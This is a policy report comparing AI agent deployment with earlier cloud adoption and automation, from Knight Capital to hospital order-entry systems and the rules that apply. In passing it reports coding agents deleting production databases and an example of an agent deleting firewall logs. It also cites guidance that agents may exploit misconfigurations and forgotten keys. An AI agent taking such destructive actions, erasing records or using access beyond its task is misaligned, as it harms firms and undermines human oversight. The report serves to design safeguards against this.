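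To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues matched similar hospitals and also used an instrumental variable, as the Israeli study of security precautions did. Their instrument was cloud adoption by hospitals in the same area, which should make a hospital more likely to adopt the cloud without otherwise affecting its breaches. That assumption is plausible but not certain, because attackers may focus more on all the hospitals in a region if many of them move to the cloud.

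The hospitals' learning may not explain all of the long-term improvement, either. Cloud providers were improving their products during the same years. Hospitals with many years of experience were also early adopters, and may have had better technical staff from the start. The paper's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so the early rise could be large or small.

Still, the pattern agrees with Angst and colleagues' study of hospitals' security technology, which found that building security into daily routines led to fewer breaches, but that the benefit took time. The pattern also makes firms harder to grade, because a hospital with excellent practices for its old systems may be inexperienced with the new one.

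*Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (Menon, Jung and Ngac, 2024) seems to contradict the early rise. Its preliminary results for 2011 to 2017 show that hospitals adopting cloud applications became less likely to have a breach. The type of service may explain the difference, since customers have fewer settings to get wrong in a finished application than in storage, but neither study tested this.

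### Federal agencies with old and new systems

The alternative to the cloud is often an old system with its own weaknesses. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied 24 federal agencies from 2012 to 2015, using the incidents that agencies reported to Congress. They expected old systems to be less secure, since these often lack modern protections and hold decades of valuable data. Some officials had argued that very old systems were safe because few hackers understood them. Pang and Tanriverdi also expected the cloud to help, because a provider can pay for better security staff than an agency and can fix a flaw for thousands of customers at once.

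The method compares each agency with itself in different years, which removes permanent differences between agencies, such as the Defense Department's appeal to foreign spies. The table shows how incidents changed with each extra percentage point of its technology budget that an agency spent on new systems or the cloud.

| Type of incident | New systems | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | −5% | About 0 |
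| Phishing and similar deception | −9% | −1.1% |
| Mishandled data | −7% | −1.5% |
| Malicious software | −6% | −1.2% |
| Paper documents | −7% | +0.6% |

Cloud spending was associated with fewer incidents in six of the nine incident counts that Pang and Tanriverdi examined, but not in the total. The later journal version, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (2022), reports a similar effect for new systems (5.6 percent fewer incidents per point) and concludes that moving old systems to the cloud was also associated with fewer incidents.

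The last row of the table, which covers incidents involving personal information on paper, such as a lost printout, is a reason for caution. New computer systems should have little effect on these incidents, yet they were associated with a larger drop in paper incidents than in incidents overall. Agencies with newer systems may print less. But agencies may also have improved their management at the same time as their technology, in which case some of the benefit attributed to new systems in the study came from better management.

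In a separate list of publicly reported breaches, however, agencies that spent more on the cloud had slightly more accidental breaches of personal information. That matches the hospitals' early experience, although the study didn't separate new cloud users from experienced ones.

The agency study is especially useful because its maturity scores are much closer to the five practices in this report's definition than a manager's own opinion would be. Each agency's inspector general, an official who audits it independently, used the same 91 measures to assess practices such as closing unneeded accounts, recording changes to settings, and planning for recovery. The average score was 74 out of 100, and the lowest was 19.

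In agencies with high governance scores, old systems were associated with a smaller increase in three types of incident: attacks that overload a service, unauthorized access, and lost or stolen equipment. Pang and Tanriverdi conclude that good governance can partly substitute for new technology, but they found no clear sign of this in the other six incident counts. They also did not test whether governance made the cloud safer, so the result supports the claim that mature organizations handle risky technology better only for old technology and some kinds of incident.

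### Is new technology riskier for firms without expertise?

Wang, Ngai and colleagues (2023), in *Information Technology Innovativeness and Data-Breach Risk*, come closer to testing which firms can safely adopt new technology. Using data on breaches from 2013 to 2021, they found that firms with more innovative technology had a higher risk of a breach. The link was weaker at firms whose managers had IT expertise and at firms whose boards had extensive connections with cybersecurity managers.

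An earlier version, in Wang's thesis *Three Essays on Organizational Determinants of Data Breach Risk* (2021), explains the method and gives an idea of the size. It covers American listed companies from 2012 to 2015, with 3,061 yearly observations. Wang scored each company on 61 technologies, and rare technologies counted for more:

> innovativeness = sum, over the technologies a firm uses, of the share of firms that do not use each one

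About 73 percent of firms had a certain kind of phone system, so having one added only 0.27 to a firm's score. Fewer than 1 percent rented their main business software over the internet, so doing that added almost a full point. Each extra point, roughly the effect of adopting one technology that hardly any other firm used, went with an increase in the chance of a breach in the same year or the next from an average of about 5 percent to 5.6 percent. The evidence for this estimate is fairly weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

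Wang offers several reasons why new technology might be dangerous. Firms may adopt a fashionable technology without asking whether it suits their security practices, and their staff have no routines for it yet. Other users haven't had time to discover its weak points, so even a careful firm has few people to learn from. A firm can fix the first two problems itself, but it can only wait for other users to gain experience.

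The finding about expertise is the best support in the cloud-era research for the idea that a new technology is riskier for less prepared firms. But expertise is a trait of the managers, and the study doesn't show what they did with it. They may have insisted on tighter access or chosen safer products.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of these studies suggest that the cloud is dangerous and others that it is safe, perhaps partly because their adopters differed in experience. Suppose that 4 percent of hospitals with their own storage have a breach each year, compared with 6 percent of hospitals that are new to the cloud and 3 percent of experienced cloud users. The average rate for cloud users would be 5.4 percent if four out of five were new, which is worse than for hospitals with their own storage, but 3.6 percent if only one in five was new, which is better.

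The same arithmetic applies to surveys of AI agents. Most firms that run agents today started recently, so current incident rates may mostly reflect beginners. If firms learn as the hospitals did, rates per agent should fall even if agents don't improve. The total number of incidents could still rise for years, because new firms keep adopting agents and experienced ones keep adding more.

### Safer defaults

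Providers eventually stopped relying on customers to find the right settings. Amazon's storage buckets were already private by default, but a customer could open one by mistake through any of several kinds of rule. In 2018 Amazon introduced a setting that blocks public access even if other rules allow it, but customers had to turn it on themselves. Cable and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, when Amazon launched a tool for finding exposed data and published security advice. The share was rising again within a year, even after the new setting became available.

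In April 2023, Amazon began turning the switch on for every new bucket. A customer who wants a public bucket now has to turn it off before granting access, so a single wrong rule is no longer enough to expose a bucket. Existing buckets kept their old settings. The Stratosphere data end before this change, so they show that optional protection wasn't enough but can't show whether the new default works. Repeating the scan for buckets created just before and just after April 2023 would be a good test of the default, because the customers in the two groups should be about equally careful.

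Snowflake made a similar change after the thefts. Since October 2024, new accounts have by default required a second proof of identity from people who log in with a password, which would have blocked the method the thieves used. The change protects software less, because software can't confirm a login on a phone and needs other protection, such as short-lived credentials. An AI agent with a static key would be vulnerable in the same way as the customers whose old passwords still worked.

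The operator of a shared service can also set conditions for joining. American hospitals exchange patient records through regional networks that require members to have strong IT governance. According to the Fox School of Business's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, Sunil Wattal and colleagues studied data on more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 and found that joining a network cut a hospital's likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. New members also adopted more security software, and the benefit was larger in states with security laws for these networks.

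This suggests that connecting to a powerful outside service can make weaker firms safer if the provider requires better practices in return. It also supports placing some duties on providers. However, the benefit was larger for hospitals with complex clinical systems, so the requirements may not have helped the least sophisticated hospitals most.

### A bucket stays as its owner set it

The comparison with agents works best for permissions. Many agents act through the same cloud accounts that people and ordinary programs use, so the lesson from Capital One, where a firewall's role was too broad, applies directly to them.

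Checking settings works less well for agents, because it shows the limits of what an agent can do but not what it will do within them. A private storage bucket stays private until someone changes a setting, so an auditor who checks it knows what it will allow until then. An agent chooses its actions, so with the same permissions it can work harmlessly for a week and then delete a database. A new version of the model may also use those permissions differently.

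An open bucket also does no harm until a stranger finds it, whereas an agent with too much access can do damage on its own, as happened at PocketOS. Internet scans for exposed systems found many open buckets, but they would miss an internal agent with permission to delete the company's records.

Safe defaults will probably be harder to set for agents than for cloud storage. Most storage buckets never need to be public, so blocking public access inconveniences few customers. But an agent is useful largely because it can change things. If the default blocks every change, firms will turn off the default, and some will grant the agent far more access than it needs so that it stops asking for permission.

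In addition, the cloud often replaced an aging system that the customer had struggled to protect, so even a clumsy migration could remove some old risks. Agents mostly lack this advantage because they usually work inside the systems a firm already has. If those systems are badly run, the agent inherits their weaknesses and adds its own mistakes.

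## What happened when organizations adopted earlier automation?

Earlier automation caused serious harm without any attacker, so its history includes the kinds of accidents that most security research leaves out. At one trading firm, weak practices clearly turned a small error into a very large loss. In hospitals and software teams, good practices probably helped, but researchers have struggled to separate their effect from that of other differences between organizations.

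### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes and left the firm with unwanted positions that cost it more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

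Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

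In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a program at the New York Stock Exchange. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated that older code. Staff installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

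Starting at about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In response to 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

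Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight's monitoring tool did not show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

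Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, even though going back to an earlier version is often a safe response to a bad release.

Knight's trading affected other investors. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

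### The rule Knight was already under

The SEC had adopted the market access rule (rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and all of it was in force eight months before the accident. The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Its central idea is that they must block a dangerous order before it reaches the market, since a later check can only measure the damage.

| What the rule required | What the SEC found at Knight |
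|---|---|
| Limits on the firm's total exposure that stop further orders | Limits for some accounts and groups, with no automatic link to the firm's orders |
| Checks that block duplicate orders and orders of the wrong price or size | Checks before orders reached the router, but no adequate ones on what left it |
| A written description of the controls | An incomplete description that left out important trading desks |
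| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| A yearly certificate of compliance from the chief executive | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The SEC concluded that either a simple double-check of the installation or treating the emails as alerts could have prevented the accident. The rule mentions neither measure. The SEC derived both from a general duty to have reasonable controls, so hindsight may have influenced that part of its reasoning. Hindsight can't explain the findings about exposure limits and duplicate orders, because the rule required controls on both before the accident.

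Knight's weakness was that it applied safeguards in only some parts of the firm. Other groups in the firm had written procedures for installing code, and one had automatic shutdowns for some of its trading strategies. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. Its staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule.

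Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The case shows in unusual detail how several missing controls can combine, and an auditor could have checked for each of them the week before the disaster. One disaster isn't enough to measure how much weak practices raise the risk.

### Three children's hospitals

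With computerized ordering, hospital doctors enter prescriptions, tests and treatments into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The software can flag a wrong dose, and nobody has to decipher handwriting. Three American children's hospitals introduced such systems between 2002 and 2007, with very different results.

Hospitals that adopted computerized order entry saw different changes in mortality. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order*, found that the death rate in Pittsburgh more than doubled among children transferred from other hospitals. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no significant change in mortality in a Seattle intensive care unit. Christopher Longhurst and eight co-authors found in 2010 that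 adjusted mortality had fallen by 20 percent at Stanford's children's hospital, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013).

| Hospital | Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | In intensive care, transferred from other hospitals | 9.6% | 6.29% |
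| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric ones | 1.01% | 0.72% |

In Pittsburgh, 36 of the 548 children admitted after the change died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjusting for other factors, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 3.3 times as high as before the change (95 percent confidence interval, 1.9 to 5.6).

Seattle's transferred children most resemble Pittsburgh's patients, but there were only 284 of them. The percentages imply 12 deaths among 125 children before the change and 10 among 159 after it. Those counts are compatible with anything from a fall of about 70 percent in the death rate to a rise of nearly 50 percent, but they are hard to reconcile with a doubling like Pittsburgh's.

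All three hospitals bought their software from Cerner, but Stanford made what Longhurst called "a tremendous amount" of changes to it, so their systems were not identical.

The hospitals also introduced it differently. Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital within six days. Its doctors had previously written orders while a sick child was still on the way, but under the new process they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) notes that the hospital also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy and that doctors and nurses were farther apart while orders were being prepared. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), a nurse had to activate each order, doctors lacked working sets of ready-made orders, and the system sometimes seemed to freeze.

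Seattle's leaders talked to Pittsburgh's before they began. Del Beccaro and colleagues report that, as a result, Seattle had standard order sets that saved time, a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and an emphasis on doctors and nurses still talking face to face.

Longhurst says in *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (Today's Hospitalist, 2010) that Stanford spent 18 months planning and tested the new system alongside the paper one. For six months after the launch, the hospital kept paper orders for critically ill premature babies because staff couldn't register them quickly enough, much the same delay that Pittsburgh had run into. But Stanford also launched its system all at once, so a sudden switch isn't necessarily dangerous if the hospital has prepared for it.

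### Was it the hospital or the software?

Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, reject treating two of the three hospitals, Pittsburgh and Seattle, as an experiment in which the product stayed the same and management varied. They call the two studies "almost non-comparable". The patients and the length of follow-up differed. Pittsburgh's data cover only five months after the change, and Longhurst says the whole increase came from the first three.

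All three studies compare a hospital with its own past, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the result. Stanford's mortality had already fallen after the hospital introduced rapid response teams in 2005, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*. The statistical evidence for the later decline is also weak, since its confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 40 percent.

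Schneider and colleagues object that Pittsburgh changed so many things at once that nobody can tell what effect the software had. This is a serious problem for conclusions about the software, but a smaller one for the maturity thesis, because most of the other changes were decisions about how to organize the work, and if those decisions caused the deaths, management mattered.

Seattle and Stanford could also learn from Pittsburgh's mistakes, so their better results may be due as much to adopting later as to being better run. Firms considering agents would have reason to improve their practices if management made the difference, but to wait for others to make the first mistakes if timing did.

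Longhurst cites a study in which 62 American hospitals tested their ordering systems with simulated patients. The systems caught only about half of the orders that would have killed a real patient. The six best hospitals used products from six different suppliers, and some of those suppliers also served hospitals that were among the worst. This is fairly good evidence that setup matters, although the study measured errors in a test rather than deaths, and Longhurst, who ran Stanford's project, has an obvious reason to credit setup.

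Later studies fit the thesis less well. In *Impact of commercial computerized provider order entry (CPOE)*, Prgomet, Li and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of intensive care units. Moving from paper to computerized ordering was associated with 85 percent fewer prescribing errors and 12 percent fewer deaths in intensive care, but no clear change in deaths hospital-wide. Results from the six studies behind the 12 percent figure varied no more than expected by chance. If a hospital's own practices determined whether the technology reduced or increased deaths, one would expect more variation, though six studies could reveal only large differences. Nearly all the reviewed studies were before-and-after comparisons, and the reviewers rated none of them as strong.

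*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) used data on older patients from 2008 to 2013. Each basic function of an electronic record system that a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function each year, which would offset the initial difference after about 15 months. Each new function a hospital added during the period was associated with a reduction of 0.21 points a year.

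The benefits of electronic health records were larger at small and nonteaching hospitals. In UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018), the researchers attribute this to large and teaching hospitals already working on quality and having less room to improve. At smaller hospitals, the new system may have prompted a broader effort to improve quality. An immature organization may therefore gain the most from a new technology even if it has more accidents while learning to use it.

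### AI and failed software releases

AI in software development is a more recent case of automation. For its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 about how their teams work. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable software delivery.

DORA measures speed, which it calls throughput, by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team releases software and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. It has two measures of instability:

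> change fail rate = releases that need immediate repair ÷ all releases

> rework rate = unplanned releases made because of an incident ÷ all releases

Both figures are shares of releases, so they adjust for exposure, which Teleport's survey of AI incidents did not. The total number of failures can still grow quickly. If a team goes from 100 releases a month to 150 and its failure rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, it has 18 failures a month instead of 10.

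In DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 percent lower throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability, according to Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026). A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

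Some firms have responded by strengthening their controls. With the help of AI, Spotify's developers more than doubled the code changes they merged each month, and the company then revised its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Human review is harder to expand. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the software company JetBrains in which teams say their reviewers are under pressure.

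DORA's best-known conclusion is that AI is an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organizations and the problems of struggling ones. This is close to the maturity thesis, but it can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that AI raises failure rates by the same proportion at every team, which adds more failures where the rate was already high. For example, if AI raises the share of failed releases by a fifth, a strong team goes from 5 to 6 percent and a weak one from 20 to 24 percent, an increase four times as large in percentage points. The stronger meaning is that the proportional increase is itself larger at weak teams, for example a half compared with a tenth at strong ones.

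DORA identifies seven practices, including a clear AI policy and a good internal platform, that it says increase AI's benefits for organizational performance. A company can perform better overall while more of its releases fail, so this finding doesn't show that the practices reduce failed releases. An example in the report's foreword also covers productivity rather than failed releases. At Adidas, teams that could change their software independently and got quick feedback reported productivity gains of 20 to 30 percent from AI, while teams that depended on slow central systems gained little or nothing.

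A survey at one point in time also can't show that AI caused the instability, because teams in a hurry may both adopt AI and release unfinished work. The respondents judged their own teams, and a failed release may not have harmed anyone.

In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the return companies get from AI. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes its message as "AI without engineering excellence just scales your problems" and describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which Faros calls a "direct counterpoint" to DORA, disputes the idea that good engineering protects a company. Its data, which follow work from planning to live use, show more output and lower quality, with a gap that widens as companies use more AI. If Faros, a vendor in this market, is right, even strong teams'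 controls may fail to keep up with AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, gives an older reason to doubt that discipline is enough. She argued that automation leaves people with the jobs they do worst, which are watching a system that almost always works and taking over when it doesn't.

People who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill, yet they have to step in when conditions are most unusual. Even motivated people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asking the operator to judge whether it is deciding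 correctly.

This complicates the maturity thesis because the problem gets worse as the automation improves. Suppose an agent makes four errors in every 1,000 payments, and a clerk who sees mistakes regularly catches 90 percent of them, so 0.4 errors per 1,000 get through. The firm then buys a better agent that makes only one error per 1,000 and keeps the same approval rule. If the clerk stops expecting mistakes and catches only half of them, 0.5 errors per 1,000 get through, slightly more than before.

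Knight's monitoring had the weakness Bainbridge described. It depended entirely on people watching a screen and remembering the limits themselves. The hospitals show that a careful organization can address this weakness. Stanford switched on only a few of the warnings that came with its software, because doctors who see too many start to ignore them. It kept alerts about wrong doses, the main danger for children, and sent warnings about drug interactions to pharmacists instead.

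Bainbridge's argument is strongest against firms that respond to risk by adding reviewers. It is weaker against limits that work without anyone's attention, although someone still has to test them occasionally. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. Few firms would respond to an agent's year of good performance by spending more on training the staff who supervise it.

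### Fixed rules and agents

The easiest lesson to apply to agents is to set the exposure limit that Knight lacked. A cap on the total value of payments an agent can make in an hour limits the loss whether the cause is forgotten code, a misread invoice or a thief who has taken control of the agent, so the firm doesn't need to predict what will go wrong. Old access keys closely resemble Knight's unused code, since they do no harm until an agent finds one.

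But a trading loss is easy to express as a number. A firm couldn't use a simple cap to catch an agent that has promised a customer a refund the firm doesn't offer, or changed a thousand addresses to plausible wrong ones. For that kind of work, firms depend more on checking samples of the results and being able to undo them.

Testing is less informative for agents than it was for Knight's router. Power Peg's fault would recur every time, so one good test in 2005 could have revealed it. An agent can handle the same task correctly many times and then get it wrong. If it passes 100 representative tests without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 errors in 10,000 actions.

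Agents may have one advantage over earlier automation. Knight's router kept buying and selling because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete, and it had no way to detect that sending millions of orders was abnormal. An agent might notice that something was wrong, or read the 97 emails. That ability would help, but a firm would be unwise to rely on it in place of a limit, because the agent would then be responsible for catching its own mistakes.

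The hospital software is a different kind of precedent because doctors still chose the drugs. If the software did harm patients in Pittsburgh, much of that harm probably came from delay. Controls on agents can also cause delays. If an agent has to wait for a person's approval before blocking a stolen credit card, the thief can keep spending. Firms that require approval for urgent work need an emergency route like the one Seattle kept for drugs, with a record of each use so that it doesn't become routine.

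## What should firms that deploy agents be required to do?

The strongest argument is for requirements that get stricter as an agent gains access and as its actions become harder to undo. Current law mostly works differently. The European Union's AI Act bases duties on an AI system's purpose, and most of its duties for deployers start no earlier than December 2027. General security laws already cover agents but seldom specify what firms must do about them, and the detailed guidance on agents is voluntary.

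### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The Act's main provision on deployers, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, applies only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. A firm that uses one must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if normal use may be creating a risk
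- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the firm controls them
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities

Employers must also tell workers before using such a system in the workplace.

An agent's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. The law firm Cooley lists employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk even if it can only read their applications, while an agent that can delete a firm's customer database usually is not. The details are unsettled because, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026.

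Classifying systems by purpose suits the Act's aim of protecting people's rights, since an unfair hiring decision does harm even if the software has little access. But it leaves out most operational accidents. The coding agents that deleted databases at PocketOS and in Jason Lemkin's project probably would not have counted as high-risk, nor would the wholesaler's invoice agent.

The deployer duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 26*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, gives the same dates.

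If a product is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Developers often replace the model inside an agent while keeping the product's name. The number of older agents covered will therefore depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

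The European Union already requires every deployer, whatever the risk, to "take measures to support" its staff in understanding AI well enough to use it. Before the Omnibus, deployers had to ensure that their staff had this understanding. The EU justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 covers only part of organizational maturity. It is strongest on oversight and logs, but it doesn't require deployers to limit an agent's access or keep a backup. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough. If an accountant finds a repeated error at the end of the year, the firm may already have deleted the records of how the error began.

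### Security duties that already apply

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any firm that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Its examples include the ability to restore personal data promptly after an incident and regular testing of security measures. A firm whose agent can delete its customer records therefore already has a legal reason to test its backups.

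NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, requires organizations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure to have access control, asset management, incident handling and backups. It mostly exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees, unless they are financially large or provide certain critical services.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, gives banks, insurers and other financial firms the most detailed duties. These firms must keep inventories of their technology, restrict access to what approved work requires, control changes, detect unusual activity and periodically test their backups. These duties cover all five practices in the definition of organizational maturity. They still apply when a bank gives a task to an agent instead of an employee.

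The United States has no general federal law of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission instead treats unreasonably weak security as an unfair or deceptive business practice. In a case against Uber, settled in 2018, it alleged that the company had let all its programs and engineers use a single key with full administrative access to its cloud data. An intruder obtained the key after an engineer posted it on a public website. An agent with a shared, static credential that grants more access than it needs would present the same problem, so the Commission could act without a new law. But a firm would still have to guess from the settlement what security is reasonable for its own agent.

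The main federal bills on frontier AI in late 2026 are aimed mostly at developers, so they would do little to fill this gap for deployers.

### Guidance written for agents

Security agencies and Singapore's government have been more specific about agents, though none of their advice is binding. The most cautious guidance is from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. Under this guidance, firms should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider whether a simpler solution would do, such as dropping a low-value process. They should then widen an agent's access in stages as they learn how it behaves.

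An example in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows why firms need to protect logs from their agents. A firm gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the IT department tells it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

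Singapore launched its own framework at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry press release. IMDA, the government body that regulates Singapore's media and telecommunications, published the current edition, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), on May 20. It incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

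According to IMDA's framework, an agent's mistakes are more likely when it has more autonomy, handles complex tasks or is exposed to untrusted outside data. They do more damage when the agent can access sensitive data or make changes, or when its actions are hard to reverse. The framework gives the example of a scheduling agent, which can easily move a meeting it put on the wrong date, but an agent that emails people outside the firm can't take a message back.

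The framework also recommends giving every agent a unique identity, tied to a responsible person or department. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Many firms would find this rule hard to follow, judging by how much access AI systems had in Teleport's survey. IMDA acknowledges that existing login systems do not work well for agents that serve several people with different permissions, or that create other agents.

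NIST is working on that problem, but slowly, and a firm that wants a finished American standard for agent credentials will have to wait. In February, a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlined a possible project on agent identity. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), summarizes those comments and still accepts more, but NIST has not yet published a draft project description. On October 27, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in a series of blog posts.

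The newest American guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026. It refers to "super intelligence (SI) agents" because American agencies have begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but it says they may also apply to deployers. It advises organizations to build their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". If that is right, a forgotten key is a risk even if nobody has told the agent about it, as PocketOS learned.

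### Where the evidence and the rules meet

Access control is the best-supported practice, but no general law requires least privilege for agents by name. The table compares the evidence for each practice with the binding rules that require it.

| Practice | Evidence that it reduces harm | Binding rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Weak: no direct comparison of incident rates, though other controls depend on it | NIS2; EU financial rules | Most small firms need not list their agents |
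| Access control | Moderate: fewer reported AI incidents, fewer insurance claims, and a clear mechanism | GDPR (in general terms); NIS2; EU financial rules; US enforcement | No general limit on what an agent's credential can reach |
| Monitored logs | Limited: fewer insurance claims, but no comparison for agents | AI Act, for high-risk systems from 2027; EU financial rules | Firms can keep logs that nobody reads |
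| Change control | Limited: strong individual cases, such as Knight Capital, but few good comparisons | EU financial rules; NIS2 in part; the US market access rule for brokers | Providers can change the model without the deployer testing it |
| Tested recovery | Limited: a clear mechanism and cases such as PocketOS, but no measured effect | GDPR; NIS2; EU financial rules | No general rule that backups be out of the agent's reach |

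The law can reasonably require some practices even when the evidence for them is weak. Nobody has measured whether firms with an inventory of agents have fewer incidents, but a firm can't narrow the access of an agent it doesn't know about. Nor does anyone need a statistical study to know that a backup can restore a deleted table. Evidence matters more when a requirement is expensive and its benefit is uncertain. For example, having a person approve every action is expensive and may not help much, because people get worse at checking a system that is nearly always right.

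The gaps also vary by type of firm. A bank in the EU already has binding duties on all five practices, while a small software company has only general duties, even if its agent can delete the records that hundreds of other businesses rely on.

### Three ways to write the rule

Suppose two firms have 40 employees each. One is an online shop with an agent that answers complaints and can issue refunds. The other is a booking company with an agent that maintains its live database, where hotels keep their reservations.

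A legislature could prescribe controls for both firms, such as an inventory, separate credentials, monitored logs, reviewed changes and a tested backup. The firms would know what to do, and an inspector could check their compliance before anything went wrong. Specific rules also leave less room for judging a firm in hindsight, as the Knight Capital case showed. But the shop would have to buy much the same protection as the booking company, and a fixed list can become outdated as agents change.

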